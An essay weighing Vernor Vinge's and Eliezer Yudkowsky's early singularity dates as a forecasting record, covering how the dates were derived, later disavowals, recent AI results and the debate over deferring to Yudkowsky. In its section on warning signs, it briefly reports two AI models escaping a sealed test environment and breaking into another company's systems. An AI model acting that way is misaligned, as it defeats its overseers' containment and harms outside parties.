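# Vinge's and Yudkowsky's early singularity dates as a forecasting track record

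## What Vinge and Yudkowsky predicted, and how they reached their dates

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI born in 1979, took up the subject as a teenager, and between 1996 and 2002 he predicted several dates for the same event, some as early as 2005. He co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later became one of the best-known people warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity.

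In arguments about AI risk, critics still cite both sets of dates as failed forecasts and as reasons to discount later warnings. Defenders answer that the critics misread the dates, that Yudkowsky has disowned his, or that the forecasts were close to right. Much of this dispute depends on the original wording. Some of the dates people cite were goals rather than predictions, and one of the cited dates, 2021, probably originated some years after the 1996 essay it is credited to.

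### The vocabulary

Futurism took the word "singularity" from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole, at which the known laws give no usable answer. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, credited Vinge with borrowing the word to describe how extrapolation breaks down when an author tries to imagine minds greater than the author's own. The Singularity in this sense is the change that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which Vinge thought prediction fails. It does not require anything to become infinite, but some graphs that people drew in the 1990s did run to infinity, and Yudkowsky complained that readers confused them with Vinge's idea.

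Superhuman intelligence is intelligence greater than that of any human. The later dispute is partly about how much greater, and at which tasks. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a mind of human quality running much faster than a brain, from a strong form that differs in kind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of such thinking would produce any human insight.

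Hardware parity is the point at which computers match the estimated raw processing power of a human brain. A machine at parity still needs the right software to be intelligent. In Yudkowsky's early usage, a seed AI is a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself repeatedly, using its improved abilities each time, until it passes human level.

A target date, by which someone wants to have finished something, can be far from their forecast of when it will actually happen.

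### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge made three slightly different statements about timing. In the abstract, he wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." In the body of the paper, he went further, saying he believed the creation itself would occur during the next thirty years. He then added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

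Vinge gave calendar years in response to the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can stay thirty years away forever if each generation repeats it, and Vinge wanted to rule that out.

The abstract predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, while the surprise range is for the creation itself. If the means arrived in 2023 and a superhuman intelligence was built in 2028, both statements would be correct, but the sentence in the body that puts the creation within thirty years would be wrong. The word "means" therefore does less to defend Vinge's forecast than it seems to. *Technological Singularity*, the version for *Whole Earth Review* (Vinge, 1993), has no abstract, so magazine readers saw only the stronger claim and the 2005–2030 range. The natural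 way to reconcile the statements is to take thirty years as what he expected and 2030 as the latest date that would not surprise him. He attached no probability to "surprised". Elsewhere in the paper he described himself, in an aside, as viewing these events from a distance of twenty years, which would put them around 2013.

He listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
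- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so close that the person using one counts as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge grouped work on networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, meaning raising human intelligence instead of building a separate AI. He thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, and he suggested that the Internet might lead to the Singularity before anything else did. He wrote that a researcher with a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He plainly did not think the Singularity had arrived in 1993, so he must have meant something more by it than a person with a computer getting a high test score.

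The first three routes depend in large part on computer hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on its steady improvement over the previous decades. To estimate how far hardware still fell short of the human brain, he cited a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between about 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, and that hardware might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion.

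These disagreements matter less than they seem to because the trend is exponential. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which take 15 to 20 years if speed doubles every eighteen months to two years. That puts parity between about 2007 and 2012. Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, which take 50 to 66 years and move parity to the 2040s or 2050s. But Vinge wrote that in that case there might never be a Singularity, and that the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain them.

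Vinge never showed how he got from the workshop's figures to 2005 and 2030. Damien Broderick, in the online *Excerpts from The Spike*, derived the same two years from the optimists' view that machines a hundred or a thousand times better would be enough. At ordinary doubling times, that view explains 2005 but gives dates well before 2030. The majority's estimate of ten to forty years fits much better, but so closely that it leaves hardly any time for software. Vinge expected software development to be slow and tricky, with many false starts, and to finish only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. On his own premises, 2030 was therefore a tight limit for AI alone. It is easier to defend as a date by which at least one of four routes would have succeeded.

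### Yudkowsky's doubling series

Yudkowsky's best-known date comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he posted online and revised over several years. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote the first version on 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen.

Yudkowsky started from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years. He took this to mean that each doubling requires two years of researchers' work, regardless of how much calendar time passes. If the researchers were AIs running on the computers they improve, each doubling would take two years of the AIs' own thinking time, which would pass sooner on a faster computer.

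Start the clock when AIs reach human equivalence. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so the next one takes a single year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 4

Each interval is half the one before it, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. At the doubling points, the speed after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*) times the human level, which is 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. The formula has no finite value at year four. Yudkowsky stated the same result two days before the essay in a mailing-list post, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), writing that computer power goes to infinity "four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". He was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that getting smarter might become harder as fast as minds became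 smarter. Yudkowsky replied that speed alone was enough to overcome any such difficulty.

Yudkowsky gave a year in a passage that Laurel Papworth, a writer on online communities, copied onto a blog in October 2005 (Papworth, 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*). He invited readers to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". He added that he would like to do it sooner.

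Those three inputs are enough to calculate only the date of hardware parity. If computers fall short of the brain by a factor *F* and their speed doubles every *D* years, parity is *D* × log₂(*F*) years away. This calculation doesn't include the four-year series. On this reading, the series begins in 2021 and ends in 2025.

The layout of the passage, however, suggests that the year is a date for the Singularity. The year comes right after a series of ever-shorter doublings that ends in the word "Singularity", and the wish to do it sooner sounds like a remark about the Singularity. The research group AI Impacts read it that way, and its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes the essay as a calculation suggesting a singularity in 2021.

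An older version of the essay fairly clearly supports reading 2021 as the date of parity. Hanson (1998) quoted it at length in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that September. In that version, Yudkowsky wrote that at the old rate of progress computers would reach human equivalence "at around 2035". Only then did he start the doublings, which would take two years, one year and six months, with infinity six months later. That puts infinity in 2039, four years after parity, just as 2025 is four years after 2021.

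It remains somewhat unclear what the dates refer to, partly because of Yudkowsky. In his letter on the meaning of the word "Singularity", first published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, he described 2035 as the result of matching Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, to the brain's processing power. Yet he listed it among attempts to calculate when the Singularity would arrive. People in these circles used the hardware date as the date of the Singularity itself. By Vinge's definition, the Singularity in the later version of the model falls between the two years, because AIs of human quality would be running at twice human speed by 2023, which is a modest case of Vinge's weak superhumanity.

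Hanson's quotation also casts doubt on the label "predicted in 1996", because it shows that the essay gave 2035, not 2021, in September 1998. AI Impacts took 2021 from version 1.2.5 and files it under 1996, but an online index dates that version, Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, to 27 May 2001. The original text of November 1996 may also have given 2035, but a quotation from 1998 cannot establish that. AI Impacts lists a 1993 analysis by a writer named Eder, who had already reached 2035 in two ways, from brain-equivalent hardware and from a population growth curve that runs to infinity at about that time. Yudkowsky called 2035 "the most famous projection" and attributed such calculations to others, so he may well have borrowed the date.

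### What Yudkowsky thought of the calculation

Hanson had quoted the passage to attack it. He argued that if more researchers meant faster doubling, doubling times should have shortened as the number of people in computer research grew over the previous half century, and they had not. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would make hardware improve twice as fast.

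Yudkowsky immediately backed down on the calculation but kept his conclusion. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He said nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He called it a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to bring the event sooner. Hanson (1998) replied the same day that it was still by far the most technical argument on timing in Yudkowsky's web pages, and that a minimum case needs defending too. In his last post of that day, Yudkowsky (1998) declined to supply equations or a fitted curve, which he said would be a "statistical lie", and stood by his "rough models".

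Yudkowsky based his own expectation at this time on what he thought he could build himself. Given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, with the Singularity following between an hour and a year later. With substantially less computing power, using a large fraction of the Internet as it then was, it would probably take ten years. His stated reason for believing that the Singularity would happen was "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He never got a Manhattan Project, so these estimates don't give a calendar date. But the same confidence in his own ability, which owed little to Moore's Law, reappears in the dates he gave over the next few years.

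### The dates from 1999 to 2002

On 1 September 1999 a correspondent asked Yudkowsky where his figure of 2020 came from. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, explained that it was how long he thought AI researchers would need "if I'm not running things". He added that he would like to have it done by 2005. His tone is joking, but he distinguishes his forecast of 2020 from his wish for 2005.

Yudkowsky (1999) drew the same distinction between a target and a forecast more formally in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document whose first full version appeared on 1 January 2000. He set a target date of 2010 for a seed AI, with 2005 preferable, and stated that "this is not the most likely date". He expected nanotechnology to become capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted a friendly outcome from AI to arrive first. He therefore based the target on how soon the weapons might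 come, not on how hard AI might be to build. He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005, or on being able to delay until 2020. Citing 2005 or 2010 from this document as a failed forecast is a misreading, though the nanotechnology forecast behind those dates can still be judged as a forecast.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the later Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a seed AI. He added a note to the plan to the effect that a small private team might manage it with fewer resources than he had thought. By January 2001 a reader named Jim Fehlinger had noticed the drift. Fehlinger recalled that the date had first been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, did not dispute this history. He told Fehlinger not to count on escaping the mortgage, because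 the range still went up to 2020, and said that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". Then he gave four reasons for the shift:

1. He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers, where he had once imagined a joint effort of the whole human race.
2. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, he argued, and the brain spends most of its vast parallel capacity making up for that slowness.
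3. Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
4. He had changed the question. He used to ask how absurd it was to expect a Social Security pension, and now asked by when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

The estimate of the brain and the pace of nanotechnology are claims about the world that other people could check. The first reason is Yudkowsky's confidence in his own design. The fourth is not evidence, since someone who plans around the earliest plausible date will name an earlier year than someone asking what is nearly certain, even if their beliefs are identical. The second reason, the estimate of the brain, may also explain why the date in the essay changed from 2035 to 2021. A thousandfold cut in that estimate removes the need for ten doublings, which at eighteen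 months each brings parity forward by fifteen years, but Yudkowsky may have had other grounds for the revision.

A year later another correspondent asked Yudkowsky whether he still expected a sudden Singularity in 2006. Yudkowsky did not remember saying that. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) estimated that it would happen between 2005 and 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015".

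| When he gave it | Date | What the date refers to | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, as of September 1998 | about 2035 | hardware parity, with infinity four years later | illustration |
| 1 September 1999 | 2020 | AI without his leadership | forecast |
| 1 September 1999 | 2005 | AI, if he had his way | wish |
| 1 January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | completion of a seed AI | target |
| 17 January 2001 | up to 2020 | the Singularity | forecast |
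| Essay, version of May 2001 | 2021 | hardware parity, with infinity in 2025 | illustration |
| 22 January 2002 | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | the Singularity | forecast |

Yudkowsky's dates moved earlier over these years, as Fehlinger saw, but how far depends on which dates are compared. The move from 2035 to 2008 is 27 years in under three. However, 2035 was a borrowed hardware date, and 2008 was partly a goal, since Yudkowsky also wrote that the Singularity Institute would like to finish in 2008 or so. Among the forecasts alone, the outer limit stayed at 2020 from 1999 to 2002. By 2001 the essay's date of 2021 was outside that limit, so it is a poor guide to what he then believed.

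Yudkowsky's range of January 2002 is the plainest forecast of the series. It includes a more likely middle, and nothing in the post suggests that the dates were a target. He later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until a Singularity outside the range no longer seemed very likely.

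## Has Vinge's date failed?

Some commentators say Vinge's forecast failed in 2023, others that it stays open until the end of 2030, and others that it is coming true now. They disagree mostly about resolution, which means how to decide whether a prediction has come true or failed. They judge different sentences of his paper and have different ideas of what superhuman intelligence would be.

### Three verdicts

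Vinge presented his paper at the end of March 1993, so his thirty years ran out in March 2023. The anonymous compiler of Boys Who Cried AI, a website listing predictions about AI, judges the prediction to have failed by then because neither superhuman intelligence nor the end of the human era had arrived. The best support for this verdict is Vinge's stronger sentence, which put the actual creation of superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Critics can fairly object to judging a forecaster by the latest date he would accept instead of the one he expected.

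The compiler makes a weaker case than this, quoting only the abstract. In it, Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era "shortly after", so people still being in charge in 2023 doesn't refute him. The compiler also leaves out Vinge's date range, yet allows Mark Zuckerberg the full ten years for a goal he set Meta in 2016 for "the next five to ten years".

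The economist John Quiggin (2026) expects a longer delay. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, he wrote that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. He mainly criticises the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the Singularity after Vinge, but if Quiggin is right, the 2030 date will fail too.

Those who call the forecast open can point out that the range was in the original paper, not added later to rescue the prediction. Some people building AI expect a result near the end of that range. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people in all areas, at "maybe around 2030, plus or minus a year".

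Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but Vinge's later work gives the claim some support. In his notes for a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose beginning and end people might dispute. During such a transition, someone could say what Altman said and others could reasonably disagree.

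Riemer and Peter (2026), two University of Sydney academics, disagreed in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They argued that the Singularity requires AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that today's models can't do this. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, stay fixed while it runs, and people start every new round of training. This test is stricter than Vinge's text supports, because he expected superhuman entities to create "still more intelligent entities", and a model could help build its successor without changing its own weights. The point about people starting the training is a stronger objection to Altman's claim, because Vinge was describing a time when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress.

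Riemer and Peter also denied that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks, they wrote, and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. But if the question makes no sense, Vinge's prediction can't have failed either. Vinge (2007) later adopted a definition that avoids this problem, describing in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". This definition compares one ability at a time, so it needs no overall ranking. If AI is as uneven as Riemer and Peter describe, the Singularity in this sense has not arrived.

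### Four readings of "superhuman"

The verdict on Vinge's range depends on which of four things people take him to have predicted.

| Reading | Met by December 2026? | Consequence for the 2005–2030 range |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts at some hard intellectual tasks | Yes | Wrong: it happened before 2005 |
| AI beats experts at nearly all intellectual tasks | No | Open |
| AI drives research without people | No, despite some unaided results | Open |
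| The human era has ended | No | No firm deadline, only "shortly after" |

AI has met the first reading, which requires success at only one hard task, but Vinge can't have meant that. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture is a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. In the same month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. But Vinge noted in 1993 that chess programs already beat almost all humans, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. On the first reading, superhuman intelligence would therefore have arrived eight years before the earliest date that he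 would have found unsurprising.

Progress on the second reading has been fast but uneven. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. It also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. However, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Unlike a proof or a program, a policy or a business plan mostly can't be checked, at least not quickly. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin found it a little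 more plausible that AI will transform coding and mathematics and leave other fields largely unchanged, but said that no one can tell for sure.

METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. From 27 hours in November 2026, that pace would give nearly fourteen doublings by the end of 2030 and a horizon of about 360,000 hours, or about 180 years of full-time work. A model with that horizon might well satisfy the second reading if its abilities extended beyond checkable tasks. Vinge would have been wary of this calculation. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of programmers, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated."

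Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal model had found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. This is one important result, but driving research without people would also mean choosing what to work on and building the next generation of AI, and people still direct both. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but as a future possibility.

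Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity and counted even the weak form, a human-like mind running faster, as superintelligence. One such machine before 2031 would therefore fulfil his forecast. Today's AI is fast, but it lacks abilities that ordinary people have, so it doesn't qualify as the weak form.

The new proofs are some evidence on the strong form, which Vinge illustrated with the gap between dogs and people. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the original. People had failed to find the result themselves, but they could follow it and improve on it, which dogs cannot do with human proofs.

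Vinge's 2007 definition requires more than weak superhumanity, since a mind of human quality that ran a thousand times faster would not necessarily surpass people in every creative dimension. He kept the date but made the standard stricter, so a machine could fulfil his 1993 forecast and still fall short of his later definition.

### People working with machines

Intelligence amplification makes it even harder to judge whether Vinge's date has failed. Vinge thought a researcher with a workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test, so a test score can't show when amplification has produced something superhuman. A recent mathematical result is also hard to classify. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. An internal Anthropic model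 produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Someone could describe this as an AI's work edited by two people or as the work of two people using a very good tool, and only the first description suggests that a superhuman mind has arrived.

If groups of people count as superhuman intelligence, the event Vinge predicted may have happened long ago. In a September 2005 talk, he remarked that humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". In an essay for *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he listed several ways the Singularity might come. He thought people would be most likely to dispute whether it had happened if it came through humanity and its networks together becoming a superhuman being. According to the headline of Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that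 when the Singularity happens*, however, he said that it will be "very obvious". Both could be true of different routes. Another route is amplifying human intelligence with computers, but Vinge never specified how far a person with a computer must outperform people without one for this to count.

### Symptoms and warning signs

Vinge also described what people should see on the way to the Singularity, and most of this is easier to check.

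Vinge expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs" until true technological unemployment arrived. AI has reached high-level work such as proving theorems, but mass unemployment has not followed. In May 2026 Altman said AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected by then.

Vinge thought the decisive step would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and imagined one of them protesting that all the earlier models had been "catatonic". Nobody can test this before the step occurs. Progress so far has looked different, with models improving visibly from one release to the next, but they have still surprised their makers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter blame the breach on poor security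 and see no sign of an awakening.

Vinge predicted the public mood well. He said that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for a while, and that the idea of the Singularity would eventually become commonplace. Even his 2024 obituary in Popular Science said that critics had "often convincingly" argued that true artificial general intelligence was out of reach. Two years later, the heads of two leading AI companies were using the word "singularity" to describe the present.

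He also expected the software to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. In the *IEEE Spectrum* report, the sceptical science writer John Horgan roughly estimated that the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second, based on a quadrillion synapses each handling about ten signals a second. Supercomputers passed that rate in 2011, more than a decade before AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics. On this estimate, hardware came first, as Vinge expected. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that brains probably also compute through genetic and hormonal processes, which could raise the figure by many orders of magnitude. If Rose is right, capable software may have arrived before hardware matched the brain.

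Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if no Singularity was coming. Overall, it didn't. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that supercomputers had reached a quadrillion operations a second and still seemed to be on Moravec's schedule. The clock speeds of ordinary processors did stop rising quickly in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations at once. Vinge had allowed for something like this in his April 2005 talk, where he said that if hardware stalled, simple, repetitive structures such as memory would probably keep improving. The sign was therefore less clear-cut than it had looked in 1993, and its absence removed one reason to rule out a Singularity without showing that one was coming.

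In his 2003 annotations to the essay, Vinge wrote that he had missed the best argument against the Singularity, which was that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He put this as a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If hardware doubled in effectiveness every two years, that maximum would rise by the same amount every two years and would not accelerate. METR's time horizons have instead been doubling. They cover mainly software tasks and are only one measure of effectiveness, but on that measure the law has not held.

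### What Vinge said about the date later

In the same 2003 annotations, Vinge called his range "reasonable". Two years later he told the Accelerating Change conference that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe.

Interviewers repeatedly asked Vinge whether the singularity was on schedule. In *Superhuman Imagination* (Reason, 2007), he said he thought it was, joked that he would stand by his claim that it wouldn't happen before 2005, and added that it might not happen at all. In March 2008 he told the technologist David Orban that progress had gone "without too many great surprises" (Orban, 2024, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*). That June, in *IEEE Spectrum*, he stood by 2030, barring a catastrophe.

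In an October 2009 interview for a science fiction convention, *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, McCauley (2009) quoted Vinge's sentence about thirty years and asked if the world was on track. Vinge replied with his range instead and said it was, which shows that he thought people should judge the range. He formally amended the forecast to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. He also said that pure AI had been "in eclipse" and that networks of small embedded computers were advancing fastest. If AI does meet his date, it will do so by a route he thought was lagging at the halfway point.

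He gave the same answer in his 2010 talk and to Ottinger in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011). In Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he said he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030, "if such a development is possible". He died on 20 March 2024 (Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)*, 2024), a year after the thirty-year period in his forecast ended.

Over those twenty-five years Vinge never moved 2030 back, so he avoided the kind of forecast Platt had complained about, one that keeps receding. But he did add conditions, and the last, in 2018, made his forecast harder to prove wrong. If 2031 begins without superhuman intelligence, his 1993 forecast will have failed. The 2018 version would fail only if the Singularity came after 2030, because if it never came, it might have been impossible. Vinge conceded elsewhere in the 1993 paper that the Singularity might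 never happen, but he put no such condition on the date range itself.

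## Should Yudkowsky's early dates count against him?

Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, but the ranges Yudkowsky gave in 2001 and 2002 both ended in 2020 without a Singularity. His critics and defenders mostly disagree about how much this should affect whether people believe him about AI now.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) makes the fullest case that Yudkowsky's early dates should count against him. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote it in response to an essay in which Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. He worried that newcomers were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it, without checking the argument. He claimed only that, on AI risk, people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of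 an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and called that extremely high.

### Two failed forecasts

Garfinkel gave six examples and considered two fairly clear-cut. The first is about nanotechnology, in the strong sense of machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought someone was virtually certain to misuse it deliberately. In Garfinkel's summary, Yudkowsky expected human extinction by default. The forecast comes from "Staring into the Singularity", which also contains the date 2021, in a version Yudkowsky updated in 1999 or later.

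In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky stated the same expectation in a form that is easier to judge. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. His midpoint was 2012, which he then moved to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and large investments. These figures assumed that research would continue at its current pace and that no Singularity would come first. No Singularity came, and no one has built the kind of nanotechnology he meant, so the outcome fell outside his 95% range. He had moved his midpoint earlier because he thought research was speeding up, which weakens the defense that it slowed down instead.

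The same document has a section on what to do if nanotechnology came first, including building survival stations in space, so he did not treat extinction as inevitable. "By default" is still a fair summary, because he thought humanity would need such measures to survive.

Garfinkel's second example is Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that his own team's AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel left out the next sentence, in which Yudkowsky called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. The caveat makes the date more tentative, but Garfinkel was at least as concerned with Yudkowsky's confidence in his technical ideas. The Singularity Institute had planned a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky thought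 that a few brilliant people using his latest theory might be able to build a general AI. Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't properly read the main technical papers, so his low opinion of them was only an impression. Yudkowsky himself no longer considers one of them, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", useful for building AI.

Garfinkel thinks these errors are informative because they resemble Yudkowsky's current views. In 1999, as now, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

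Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. In later reflections on the essay, he explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, and came away thinking that a dramatic and confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He then used the first examples that came to mind. Examples chosen this way can show that Yudkowsky made serious mistakes, but not how often he makes them, because Garfinkel didn't count the forecasts that came true.

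### Youth, disavowal and goals

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he posted the first version of his essay in November 1996. Some of Garfinkel's critics said that quoting such work was like digging up someone's bad high-school essay. This defence is weaker for the later forecasts, since Yudkowsky was twenty when he published the *Plan* and twenty-two when he gave his range in January 2002. It doesn't fully cover the 1996 essay either, because the text people now quote is partly the work of an adult. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* noticed that the essay mentions the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and could find no version from before that year.

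Garfinkel also rejected the comparison. Teenagers often hold silly opinions, he wrote, but very few conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. This is a good reason to treat the nanotechnology forecast as a serious belief, but a weaker reason to think that Yudkowsky still forecasts the same way more than twenty years later.

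Yudkowsky has disowned his early writing, with two different cut-offs. In one statement, he calls everything dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. In another, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Only the first statement covers his plainest forecast, which dates from January 2002.

Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had disowned the wrong mistake. When Yudkowsky writes about his early errors, he mostly explains why he took so long to see that making an AI safe would be difficult and important. Garfinkel knew of nowhere that Yudkowsky had examined why his early forecasts failed or what this meant for his current ones.

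Yudkowsky had discussed the dates six months earlier. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a series of imaginary conversations. In one, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, brings up "a certain teenaged futurist". Yudkowsky then quotes his own 1999 forecast that AI would surpass human level in 2020 and that a war would be fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He concedes that his younger self was "plainly and simply wrong" and credits him with noticing. He also excuses him for not giving probabilities, saying that almost nobody did so in 1999.

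That excuse doesn't fit what Yudkowsky wrote at the time. The *Plan* contains his probability ranges for nanotechnology and advice to express beliefs in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", so he knew how to state his uncertainty but stated too little of it. The passage from 2021 answers the charge that he never admitted his early dates were wrong, but it doesn't explain why someone who was wrong about imminent doom from nanotechnology should be trusted about imminent doom from AI, which was Garfinkel's main complaint.

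Another defence is that many of the early dates were goals. That defence applies to the dates 2005 and 2010 in the *Plan*, but not to the ranges of 2001 and 2002 or the nanotechnology estimate.

### Originality and overconfidence

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to Garfinkel's essay for a different reason. He argued in the comments that forecasting in a new field is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He said most people with cleaner records have them because they lacked the early insights and so never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's general view of the world a lot of weight.

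Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker may not assign unusually accurate probabilities. He thought originality matters most when people are deciding whether to take an idea seriously, and that his readers had already decided this about AI risk. They now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%. He later added that a person can be early because they are too confident. Someone who commits to an idea before the evidence supports it will look far-sighted if it turns out to be true, so being first is partly a sign of overconfidence.

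Ngo tried to show with numbers that overconfidence matters less than it seems to. Suppose a donor is considering a project that is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. The donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, gives it 30% of the weight, and gives the other researchers the remaining 70%:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

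The project now looks about twice as good as it would on the other researchers' figure alone. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in this kind of grant-making.

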